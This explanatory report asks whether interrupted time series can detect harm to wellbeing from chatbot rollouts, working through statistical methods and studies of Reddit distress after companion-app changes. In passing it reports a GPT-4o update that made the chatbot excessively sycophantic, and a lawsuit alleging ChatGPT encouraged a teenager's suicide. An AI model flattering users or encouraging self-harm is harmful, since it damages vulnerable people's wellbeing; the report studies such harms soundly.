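# Can interrupted time series detect harm to wellbeing from chatbot rollouts?

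## What would it mean to measure a chatbot's effect on a population's wellbeing?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and more than a billion people now use it or one of its rivals for writing, study, practical advice and sometimes company. Whether this has made people happier, lonelier or more ill is a question of cause and effect. Researchers can study such questions with an interrupted time series, which compares an outcome after an event with what earlier data on that outcome predicted. Whether the method can work for chatbots depends first on which outcome researchers measure, and in which people.

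### How researchers measure wellbeing

The broadest measure is life satisfaction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes standard questions for national statistics offices. *Core and extended survey modules* (OECD, 2025) gives the main one: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and statisticians report the mean and the share who answer 4 or lower. By the OECD's count, close to 90% of its member states collect life satisfaction data. The OECD's guidelines also include questions about mood, such as how worried or calm a person felt yesterday. These suit studies of dated events because each answer refers to a known day. However, measurements of a single day are noisy, and the OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

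Symptom scales, such as the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), are designed to detect illness. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) counts a total of 10 or more as depression, which is a screening result and not a doctor's diagnosis. By that rule, 8.2% of Americans aged 12 and over had depression in 2013–2014, and 13.1% did between August 2021 and August 2023. The later figure combines interviews from before and after ChatGPT's launch, and the survey had only four rounds in the whole decade, so nobody could use this series to tell when the rate changed.

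Loneliness has its own scales, such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, but short surveys often use a single item. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI and included the statement "I feel lonely" in a six-item wellbeing scale. The choice of measure can determine whether a study finds an effect. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people who gave up chatbots for two weeks became slightly less lonely than a comparison group, but their mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

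Other measures don't need a questionnaire. Emergency departments across the United States send visit records to public health authorities, usually within a day. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, 2026) used these records to calculate the number of suspected attempts per 10,000 visits of any kind. This rate misses attempts that never reach a hospital, and it can also change because people go to hospital more or less often for other reasons.

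Suicide deaths are the gravest outcome, and they are rare. The United States had 48,824 in 2024, while an estimated 2.2 million adults attempted suicide and 14.3 million seriously thought about it, according to *Suicide Data and Statistics* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Final death figures arrive about 11 months after the year ends (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*).

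Some researchers look for distress in what people write online. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) does this with Reddit posts. It warns that people who discuss their troubles in public may overrepresent extreme experiences, and that a post about distress doesn't establish a diagnosis or a cause.

Interrupted time series work best with frequent measurements, but the wellbeing outcomes recorded daily or monthly are mostly severe and rare. Milder states such as loneliness, which a chatbot could more plausibly shift in large numbers of people, tend to be measured in surveys that run once a year or less often.

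### Whose wellbeing, and compared with what?

People who ask whether chatbots harm wellbeing may have any of three questions in mind:

- **The whole population.** How would average wellbeing in a country differ if chatbots had never spread there?
- **The average user.** How would the people who use chatbots be doing, on average, without them?
- **One model version.** How does a particular update affect people who were already using the version before it?

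A chatbot's effect on a population includes its effect on people who never use one. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, which is a person's own use of AI, and ambient exposure, which reaches people through institutions and other people, whether or not they use AI themselves. For instance, a non-user may have a friend who has stopped calling them for advice. Some participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues described the reverse, saying that without a chatbot they went back to asking relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas. Those relatives and colleagues were not in the trial, so its result leaves out any benefit to them.

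The effect of a new chatbot version is measured against the older model. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, had made it excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes a trial that assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic ones ended up less satisfied with their in-person social contact. This is evidence about how to build a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether either group would have done better without one, because everyone in the trial was assigned one.

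The three answers can differ in sign, and a newspaper could report any of them as "the effect of ChatGPT". Suppose, with invented numbers, that users would rate their lives at 7.0 without a chatbot, 7.2 with the old version and 7.1 with the new one. The update lowers their rating by 0.1, but they are still 0.1 better off than with no chatbot. Suppose also that users make up half the population, and that the other half rate their lives 0.2 lower because their friends call less often. Average wellbeing is then 0.05 lower than it would have been without the chatbot (half of +0.1 plus half of −0.2).

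### The missing comparison

All three questions compare what happened with what would have happened without the event, which researchers call the counterfactual. No survey can record the counterfactual, so every method has to estimate it from other data, and methods differ mainly in which data they use.

*Methodological Considerations for Use of Routine Health Information System Data*, a paper on evaluating malaria programmes, notes that a simple before-and-after difference assumes the outcome would have stayed at its earlier level without the intervention. Wellbeing is rarely that stable. According to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*, US suicide deaths peaked at 49,476 in 2022 and fell to 48,824 in 2024. ChatGPT launched near the end of 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute the 652 fewer deaths a year to ChatGPT, but there is no reason to believe it caused the drop.

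Without a control group, a study can overstate an app's effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a purpose-built wellbeing app among students. Loneliness fell over the semester among those who had the app, but it also fell among those still waiting for it, probably because students make friends as the term goes on. The app's effect was only the difference between the two falls.

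If an outcome was already improving before a chatbot launched, a before-and-after comparison can get the direction of the effect wrong. In a hypothetical country, the share of adults scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9 had been falling by one percentage point a year when a chatbot launched between years 4 and 5.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share (%) | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
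| Expected path (%) | | | | | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Difference (points) | | | | | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 |

The average share of adults with depression fell from 12.5% before launch to 9.75% after it, but it would have fallen to 8.5% had the old trend continued. Depression is still declining in this country, but only half as fast as before, and by year 8 there are 20,000 more people with depression per million adults than there would have been under the old trend. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, illustrate the same situation for organisations that introduce an AI system while their results are already improving. Average results rise afterwards even though the system has done net harm.

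The expected path also depends on an assumption, that the old trend would have continued, which can be badly wrong. Among Americans aged 12 to 17, Singichetti and colleagues found 99.6 suspected suicide attempts per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021, then 82.9, 78.2, 73.3 and 78.9 in the next four years. The average for 2023–2025 is well below that for 2021–2022, so the plain comparison shows improvement. But a straight line through the first two years predicts 32.8 for 2025, which makes the actual figure look catastrophic. The same line falls below zero in 2027. Attempts had been unusually high during the pandemic, and such a steep fall could not continue. Two years is far too short for a baseline, which is the pre-launch data used to estimate the expected path.

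### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Public concern about chatbots grew largely out of individual stories. In 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, discusses that case alongside others in which users developed delusions. Such reports matter because rare and severe harms often come to light this way, long before anyone has run a formal study.

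The largest collections of cases are still small, and they consist of people who came forward. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that a support group had gathered through a form on its website. Clinicians judged that 102 of them (55%) described delusional beliefs, and four reported a death by suicide. Because these people chose to report harm, the 55% doesn't measure how common delusions are among users. Where the accounts gave a date, the problems mostly began between April and September 2025. That timing is consistent with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but also with an increase in the number of users, and Morrin and colleagues present their findings only as an early signal. News coverage is even more selective. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events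 Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 articles about 36 cases, with suicide the most frequent outcome, and point out that they had no count of users from which to calculate a rate.

Even a complete count of cases would have to be compared with the number expected if chatbots had no effect. About 52% of Americans use a chatbot weekly, according to a survey that Mills Rodrigo cites. If weekly users had the same suicide risk as everyone else and chatbots had no effect, then at today's level of use, roughly 25,000 of the 48,824 people who died by suicide in 2024 would have been weekly users. The true figure will differ, partly because chatbot users are younger than the population as a whole. Still, some of those people would have talked to a chatbot about their despair. A few dozen documented cases cannot show whether the real total is above or below 25,000, and suicides that a chatbot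 helped to prevent do not lead to lawsuits.

### Why an ordinary trial struggles

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the product at random, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the group without the product supplies the counterfactual. The student app was easy to test this way because none of the participants had it yet. It is hard to assemble a comparison group without ChatGPT. Adults who still avoid chatbots in late 2026 are unusual, and giving them one would show its effect only on late and reluctant adopters.

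Zhao and colleagues therefore took chatbots away. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with a browser extension to block access. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, and the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another). This is the best direct evidence so far on the average-user question, but it has limits. Everyone in the trial had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, which leaves out the people most attached to it. Uneven dropout can also distort the comparison, as 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the trial period, against 74% of the one-day group. About a fifth of those who finished the longer abstention had broken it at some point. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments on AI to studying diet by measuring a single meal,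 and two weeks without a chatbot may not undo any effects of three years of use.

No trial of this size could measure effects on rare outcomes such as suicide. At the US suicide rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to follow about 190,000 people for two weeks to expect one death.

### What a time series offers instead

An interrupted time series doesn't need a group of non-users, because it compares a population with its own past. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Nobody could have randomly assigned Italians to live without the ban, but hospitals were already recording admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies before it began. In 59 months of data, admissions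 after the ban were about 11% lower than the earlier months predicted. Slow changes, such as population ageing, bias the estimate little because they are already part of the earlier trend. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call the method arguably the "next best" approach when a trial is impossible.

Routine records are useful for studying chatbots because they cover millions of people for years, including those who never use the product, and are large enough to contain rare events. But Lopez Bernal and colleagues write that the event in an interrupted time series needs a clear starting point, and that the outcome should respond either quickly or after a known delay. A smoking ban meets both conditions better than a product that people take up gradually.

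The choice of series also determines which effect the method can estimate. National figures on suicide or life satisfaction can be used to estimate effects on the whole population, while repeated measurements of a fixed group of users before and after a model update can be used to estimate the effect of that version. The average effect of chatbots on their users is harder to estimate because people start using them at different times and for their own reasons. Someone who turns to a chatbot in a bad month may well feel better or worse the next month for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

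## How does an interrupted time series turn past data into an expected path?

Most researchers forecast the expected path by extending a straight line fitted to the baseline, according to *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* (Nguyen, Turner and colleagues, 2026). The paper puts the number of interrupted time series studies published since 2000 at about 19,000. Working out how far the forecast could be wrong by chance is harder than extending the line, and that margin often determines whether researchers report an effect.

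Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country surveys its adults every month and records the share who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. It has 48 months of results when a chatbot launches. A straight line fits them well, starting at 12.0% in month 0 and rising by 0.02 percentage points a month. Individual months scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. In the 12 months after launch, the observed share averages 0.5 points above the extended line. If the gap is real, that is 5,000 more people with depression per million adults.

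### Segmented regression

The usual model is a segmented regression, a line that may break at the event:

Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D(t) + b3·(t − T)·D(t) + e(t)

Y(t) is the share with depression in month t, and T is the month of the launch, here month 49. D(t) works as a switch, with the value 0 in every month before the launch and 1 from the launch onwards. The other terms are:

- b0, the height of the line at the start (12.0)
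- b1, the monthly rise before the launch (0.02)
- b2, the level change, or the size of any jump at the launch
- b3, the slope change, or how much faster the share rises each month after the launch than before it
- e(t), the error, which is whatever the line fails to explain in month t

Before the launch the switch is at 0, so the b2 and b3 terms are zero, leaving the old line, b0 + b1·t. The expected path is this line continued into the months after launch. It gives 12.98% for month 49 and 13.20% for month 60, and averages 13.09% over the year. The observed average was 13.59%.

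That half-point gap could have come about in different ways. Depression may have jumped by 0.5 points at launch and stayed that far above the expected path (b2 = 0.5, b3 = 0). Or there may have been no jump, and the share began to rise by an extra 0.09 points a month (b2 = 0, b3 = 0.09). The gap would then reach 1.0 point by month 60 and, if nothing changed, 2.1 points a year later. The yearly average is the same in both cases, but the monthly figures may show which one happened.

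Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide before the analysis whether to look for a level change, a slope change or both, based on what they already know about the event's likely effect. Analysts who try several shapes and keep the best-fitting one are more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect. A level change made sense for the Italian smoking ban because there was evidence that the acute heart risks of passive smoking fade soon after exposure ends. A product that people adopt over months or years would more plausibly change the slope.

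The (t − T) in the equation is easy to get wrong. The tutorial by Lopez Bernal and colleagues originally multiplied b3 by t alone. This gives the same fitted lines, but b2 then measures the gap between the two lines at month 0, four years before the launch. If the example had a slope change and no jump, b2 would be about −4.5, and a careless reader would report that the chatbot immediately cut depression by 4.5 points. In a *Corrigendum* to the tutorial, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) replaced the equation with the one above.

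Researchers can fit this equation to all 60 months at once, or they can fit a line to the 48 baseline months only and compare its forecast with what followed. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions* (Stockton, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) compares the two strategies. Fitting all the months together tends to give more precise estimates, but the analyst has to specify the shape of the effect correctly. Forecasting from the baseline doesn't require this, so it is the better choice when the effect may be delayed or the event comes late in the series. The two strategies can give noticeably different answers. In estimates of how many additional pregnancies followed a 2021 abortion ban in Texas, one version of the paper's model gave about 43,000 when fitted to the whole series and about 35,000 when used to forecast. The margins of error for both estimates included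 zero.

### How far off could the forecast be?

Even if the chatbot did nothing, the observed average would not land exactly on the forecast. The 12 months after launch have their own random scatter. The line is also uncertain, because it was drawn through 48 scattered points, and a small error in its slope grows as the line extends. Statisticians add up these two sources as variances (squared standard deviations). If each month's error is independent of the others, the sum goes as follows:

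- Scatter in the average of 12 new months: 0.4² ÷ 12 = 0.0133
- Uncertainty in the extended line: 0.4² × (1/48 + 30²/9,212) = 0.0190
- Total: 0.0323, whose square root is 0.18
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.18 = 0.35 points

In the second line, 1/48 reflects uncertainty about the baseline's height at its midpoint, and the other fraction reflects uncertainty about its slope. The middle of the forecast year is 30 months after the middle of the baseline, and 9,212 is the sum of the squared distances of the 48 baseline months from their midpoint.

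The forecast for the year is therefore 13.09% plus or minus 0.35 points, or 12.74% to 13.44%. The observed 13.59% is above this range. If the chatbot had no effect and the old trend continued, chance would produce a gap this large in about one in 200 such studies, so the rise looks real. A single month would have been much weaker evidence, since the 95% forecast interval for month 60 is plus or minus 0.84 points.

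More than half of the total variance comes from estimating the line, so longer follow-up has limited benefit. With 24 months of follow-up instead of 12, the margin is still 0.35, because the added uncertainty from extending the line further cancels the benefit of averaging more months. A baseline of 96 months would cut the margin to 0.29, but only if the same straight line held for all eight years. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that older data can make the analysis worse when the historical trend has changed.

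### When neighbouring months resemble each other

Independent errors are a convenient assumption, and for depression a doubtful one. A wave of layoffs or a bad flu season can keep the share above the line for several months in a row. This is autocorrelation, and the simplest description of it is:

e(t) = ρ·e(t − 1) + w(t)

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the strength of the autocorrelation and w(t) is new random noise each month. With ρ = 0.5, if one month is 0.4 points above the line, we expect the next to be about 0.2 above it and the one after that about 0.1.

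Months that partly repeat each other carry less information than the same number of independent ones. In a long series, the variance of an average grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 3 when ρ is 0.5. The 48 baseline months are then worth about 16 independent months, and the 12 months after launch about 4. The margin grows by the square root of 3:

0.35 × 1.73 = 0.61 points

The forecast range is now 12.48% to 13.70%, which includes the observed 13.59%. The data, the line and the half-point gap are unchanged, but the gap can no longer be distinguished from chance. The factor of 3 is an approximation that slightly overstates the problem in short series, but an exact calculation for 48 and 12 months gives a margin of 0.57 points, which leads to the same conclusion.

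| Autocorrelation (ρ) | 95% margin (points) | Does a gap of 0.5 stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | No |

A gap within the margin of error is not evidence that a rollout was safe. With a margin of 0.61 percentage points, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 1.1 points, which would be 11,000 more people per million adults.

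The rise in depression stops being statistically significant when ρ passes a value somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4, and real series fall on both sides of that. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed 190 published series, mostly from evaluations of health policy and medical practice. By one of its methods, the median autocorrelation was 0.20, and a quarter of the series had more than 0.54. Short series rarely gave a precise estimate. In most series with fewer than 48 points, the range of plausible values included zero. The invented country has 48 baseline months, so an estimate of 0.5 would be uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction. The margin on the gap could then be anything from 0.45 to 0.93, and an analyst might not be able to say whether the rise was statistically significant.

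Some methods of allowing for autocorrelation keep the original line and widen the margins, while others estimate ρ and the line together. Turner and colleagues ran six methods, including one that ignores autocorrelation, on every series they could. Depending on the pair compared, two methods led to different conclusions about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of the series.

A graph of the fitted lines may not reveal autocorrelation. In *Proportion Outcomes in Interrupted Time Series Analysis*, Linden (2026) re-analysed monthly data on opioid prescribing by US doctors who treat military veterans. A plain regression and one that allowed for autocorrelation produced similar lines, even though the errors were clearly correlated (ρ = 0.26). Linden recommends testing the errors for autocorrelation, choosing the simplest model that accounts for it, and then testing whether any remains.

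Linden also warns that a straight-line model can produce impossible percentages, below 0 or above 100. When he fitted one to data from a Kenyan hospital, where the use of preventive antibiotics before surgery went from rare to nearly universal, 35 of the 66 weekly confidence intervals included such values. Regressions designed for proportions avoid this. The depression example, at 12% or 13%, is far enough from zero for a straight line to be harmless, but the choice of model matters for rarer outcomes.

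### Seasons

Many health outcomes vary with the season. Suppose depression in the example usually runs half a point above its yearly average in winter, and the chatbot launches at the end of November, as ChatGPT did. An analyst who looked only at December to February would find the half-point gap even if the chatbot had no effect. A full year of follow-up largely removes this problem because it includes every month once. For shorter or uneven periods, the model has to include a seasonal pattern estimated from the baseline.

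The most direct way to adjust for season is to give each calendar month its own adjustment, which adds 11 numbers to estimate. A wave with a 12-month cycle adds only two, but it assumes that the outcome rises and falls smoothly over the year. The third option is seasonal differencing, in which the analyst subtracts the value a year earlier from each month's value. In the example, the year-on-year rise under the old trend would be 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 points. If the last baseline year lay on the trend line, the observed rise is 0.74 points, and the gap is again 0.5. This method loses the first 12 months of data, because there are no earlier values to subtract from them.

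Seasonal adjustment also removes some autocorrelation, because winter months resemble each other partly due to the season. Lopez Bernal and colleagues find that in many health datasets little autocorrelation remains once the model accounts for season. In their smoking ban data, seasonal adjustment changed the estimated fall only slightly, from 10.6% to 11.5%.

### ARIMA models

A straight-line model predicts each month's value from its date, so a rising line puts month 60 above month 50 only because it is later. An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model predicts each month from the months just before it. *Impact of China's zero mark-up drug policy on drug cost* credits the interrupted time series design to the statisticians George Box and George Tiao, who in 1975 showed how to add an event with a known date to models of this type. *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and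 restaurants in Cataluña* reports that researchers have since applied their technique to policies such as seat-belt laws in eight US states.

Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, explain the three parts behind the name:

- The autoregressive part predicts this month's value from a fraction of recent values, so that a high month raises the forecast for the next one.
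- The integrated part replaces levels with changes from one month to the next, which removes a steady trend. In the example these changes average 0.02 points.
- The moving average part lets recent forecast errors carry over into the current month.

The analyst, often with software, chooses how many past months each part should use, then checks that the remaining errors look like pure noise. To estimate an effect, the analyst adds a step (a lasting level change), a ramp (a slope change) or a pulse (a jump that soon disappears). ARIMA models can also describe an effect that builds up and then levels off, which suits a gradually spreading product better than a sudden jump does. Such an effect might add 0.1 points to the depression share in the first month, 0.18 in the second and 0.24 in the third, with each increase 80% as large as the one before, until the total settles at 0.5.

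Schaffer and colleagues demonstrate the method on 48 months of Australian prescription records. In January 2014 the government stopped allowing refills on new prescriptions for low-dose tablets of quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors were prescribing for unapproved purposes. Dispensing had been rising, with a peak every December, when patients stocked up before their annual subsidy reset. After removing the trend and the seasonal cycle, the model estimated an immediate drop of 3,285 dispensings a month and a further drop of 1,397 each month. By these estimates, dispensing was 4,682 below the forecast in January and 6,079 below it in February.

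An ARIMA model can manage with fewer than 50 observations when the series is simple, and needs more when the data are noisy or seasonal. Textbooks often give 50 as the minimum, but Schaffer and colleagues trace this rule to a remark by Box and a co-author and say it has no empirical basis.

### Bayesian structural time series

The straight line in the example has one slope for all 48 months. A Bayesian structural time series model lets the level and the slope drift. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) describes a version developed at Google to measure the effects of advertising. In its trend component, each month's level equals last month's level plus the current slope plus a small random change, and the slope also changes randomly. The analyst can add a seasonal pattern and one or more control series, which are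 series affected by the same background influences as the outcome but not by the event.

If the nudges are zero, the model reduces to a straight line. The larger they are, the more the forecast depends on recent months and the faster its uncertainty grows. Suppose the underlying level of depression drifts by 0.1 points in a typical month. Monthly drifts in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical distance from the starting point is 0.2 points after four months and 0.35 after twelve. By then the accumulated drift is nearly as large as the monthly noise.

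The model is Bayesian because it begins with a prior and updates it with the baseline data. A prior is a stated range of plausible values for quantities such as the size of the nudges. The model then simulates thousands of ways the series might have continued without the event. Subtracting each simulation from the observed data gives thousands of estimates of the effect, and the middle 95% of them form the interval.

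The prior can matter a good deal. CRAN's *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models*, the manual for Google's free software, gives a default that allows for very little drift and suits stable data such as web searches. It recommends a value ten times larger when in doubt, but warns that this sometimes makes the intervals unrealistically wide. Few wellbeing series are as stable as web searches, so an analyst who keeps the default may get intervals that are too narrow.

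Brodersen and colleagues checked their method against a randomised experiment, in which an advertiser ran a campaign in 95 of 190 US market areas, chosen at random. Analysis of the experiment found 84,700 additional clicks. The time series model estimated 88,400 when it used the areas without advertising as control series, and 85,900 when the researchers replaced those areas with public data on related web searches. These estimates are impressively close, but the effect was large, at about a fifth of all clicks, and good control series were available. In simulations, the model missed about 90% of effects of 1% or smaller but detected most effects of 25%. The half-point gap in the example is a rise of about 4% on the forecast, which falls between these sizes.

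The method did worse in simulations by Stockton and colleagues, which had only 39 time points and an earlier disruption, similar to the COVID-19 pandemic, ten points before the event. Its estimates were biased in several scenarios, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect anywhere from under 1% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. Stockton and colleagues got better results by combining several models, each built on a different assumption about how the earlier disruption unfolded. Any wellbeing series that spans both 2020 and ChatGPT's launch contains a disruption of this kind.

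With so many defensible methods, analysts could try several and report the one they like. A specific protocol published in advance guards against this if the researchers follow it. Nguyen, Korevaar and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods*, compared protocols with final reports for 44 interrupted time series studies. The protocol, the report or both omitted how the researchers would adjust for autocorrelation in 77% of the studies, and for seasonality in 82%. In 10 of the 44, the researchers had changed their main statistical method in a way that could have affected the results. All of these studies had published protocols, and practice is unlikely to be better in studies that did not.

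### What every version assumes

Whichever model produces the forecast, the gap between forecast and observation measures the chatbot's effect only if several things are true.

1. The launch did not affect the baseline. People sometimes react to an event before it happens. Schaffer and colleagues cite the sedative alprazolam, which Australian doctors began to prescribe less once the government had announced restrictions but before these took effect. Stockton and colleagues suggest dating the event from its announcement in such cases.

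2. The earlier pattern would have continued. If the old rise of 0.02 points a month had been about to speed up to 0.10 for unrelated reasons, that would account for the entire gap.

3. Nothing else that affects the outcome changed at about the same time. A recession that began in the month of the launch would be part of the gap too, and a single series offers no way to separate the two. This is the main reason for adding a control series.

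4. The measured group stayed the same. Suppose 25% of adults under 30 have depression and 10% of older adults do. If the under-30s grew from 20% to 23.3% of the people who answered the survey, the overall share would rise by half a point without anyone's health having changed.

5. The measure stayed the same. If the survey moved from telephone to web in the launch month, and people admit to more symptoms on a screen than to an interviewer, depression would appear to jump. Lopez Bernal and colleagues single out changes in how routine data are recorded as a source of bias when they coincide with the event.

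The margins of 0.35 and 0.61 points include only random scatter around the forecast, not the error that would result if these assumptions were false. Collecting more data would narrow the margins even if the forecast were wrong.

Researchers can test some of this with a placebo launch date. In the example, they would pretend that the chatbot launched in month 37, fit the line to the first 36 months and forecast the next 12. Since nothing happened in month 37, the forecast should match the data to within about 0.4 points if the errors are independent. A larger gap suggests that the trend was unstable or that the margins are too narrow. But the test uses only data from before the real launch, so it can't detect other changes that happened at the same time as the launch, such as a recession, a new questionnaire or a shift in who answers the survey.

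## What have interrupted time series found about chatbots so far?

A brief search found no study linking a chatbot's launch to the wellbeing of a whole population. The search did not cover research on emergency visits or helplines, so such a study may exist. Most of the interrupted time series it found use posts from Reddit, a website of public forums (subreddits) where people write under pseudonyms. Two are large. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much distress people expressed when companies changed or shut down AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the topics people post about shift when OpenAI releases a new model.

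A few other studies are relevant but don't answer the question directly. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) includes an interrupted time series around the launch of an AI feature, but it measures the wording and results of petitions, not wellbeing. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) studies a Chinese counselling platform with 43 million registered patients. In February 2023, the platform let an AI agent reply to posts in one of its two main subforums. This provides a clear start date and a second subforum for comparison, though everyone on the platform was already looking for help. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares Reddit users who started using AI companions with similar people who didn't, and reports mixed effects.

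### Distress when a companion changes or disappears

Do and colleagues identified 30 times between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended a service that people used for companionship. Eleven were withdrawals, such as the closure of the companion app Soulmate, or OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In the other cases, the companion remained available but changed. For example, Replika removed erotic role-play, Chai hid conversations more than 14 days old, and Character.AI first limited and then ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Nineteen of the 30 events had a clear starting date and enough Reddit activity to analyse.

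They gathered the 7.1 million posts and comments made in 44 subreddits devoted to these platforms from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Software then checked each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thinking. It had been trained on the wording of posts in forums on those subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, and was right about 90% of the time in earlier tests. The outcome was the share of each day's posts and comments that the software flagged. Two further measures scored the language of grief, one for its emotional intensity (activation) and one for how positive or negative it was (valence).

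### One model for 19 events

With only 14 days of follow-up, a single event gives a noisy estimate. Do and colleagues therefore fitted all 19 at once, using a segmented regression with an extra layer. Leaving out some detail, the equation for event i on day t is:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(i)·t + c(i)·X(i,t) + θ(i)·D(t) + ψ(i)·t·D(t) + e(i,t)

The first two terms are the old straight line, and the switch D(t) turns on at day 0, the day of the disruption. X(i,t) is the control series, θ(i) (theta) is the level change and ψ(i) (psi) is the slope change. Each event has its own values for all of these.

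The extra layer makes the model hierarchical, meaning that it treats the 19 level changes as draws from a common distribution, whose average is the effect of a typical disruption. Each event's estimate moves towards that average, and the noisier the event's own data, the further it moves, so a small forum with an unusual fortnight can't dominate the results. In an invented example, one forum's data give an estimated jump of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20, while jumps across events average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The model weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty, which gives the forum's own data a weight of 25 and the average a weight of 100. The combined estimate is (25 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.10) ÷ 125 = 0.16.

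The control series come from three forums that the disruptions did not directly affect:

- r/movies, for the general mood of Reddit
- r/mentalhealth, for outside events that change how people talk about mental health
- r/alexa, for a talking technology that people seldom treat as a companion

If anxious language rises in r/mentalhealth after an event such as an election, and a companion forum usually moves with it, the expected path for the companion forum rises too. The controls can't adjust for news that mainly concerns AI companions. Character.AI restricted its under-18 users after intense legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Coverage of such a case could increase talk of suicide on companion forums even if the company changed nothing. Half of the 30 disruptions had safety or regulatory reasons, so others may have the same problem.

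The equation also has no term for autocorrelation, which daily forum data probably contain, so estimates for single events are likely to look more certain than they are. The average across events is partly protected from this problem, because its margin of error also reflects how much the 19 jumps differ.

### How large were the changes?

For a typical event, three kinds of distressed expression rose at once:

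| Expression | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thinking | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

Odds are the number of flagged items divided by the number unflagged. If the software flagged 20 in every 1,000 items for suicidal thinking, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 22. Grief activation rose by 0.23 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Depression and loneliness showed no average rise that met the researchers' standard for reporting.

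That standard is unusual, and it explains why the rise in suicidal expression counts as a finding even though its interval includes a small fall. Many researchers report an effect only if the 95% interval excludes zero. Do and colleagues instead calculated the chance that each estimate had the wrong sign, such as a reported rise that was really a fall. They ranked the estimates from most to least certain and kept as many as they could while the average chance of a wrong sign among those kept stayed at or below 5%. The chance was about 4% for suicidal expression. It was about 10% for grief activation, which still passed because more certain estimates brought the average down.

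The model estimated ten effects for each of seven outcomes, and 22 of the 70 passed. Of those 22, 15 have intervals that include zero. If the calculations are right, about one of the 22 has the wrong sign, and nobody can tell which. The rule also doesn't guard against overestimating the size of an effect. If suicidal expression had really risen by 0.5%, an estimate of 11.5% would still count as correct because the sign is right.

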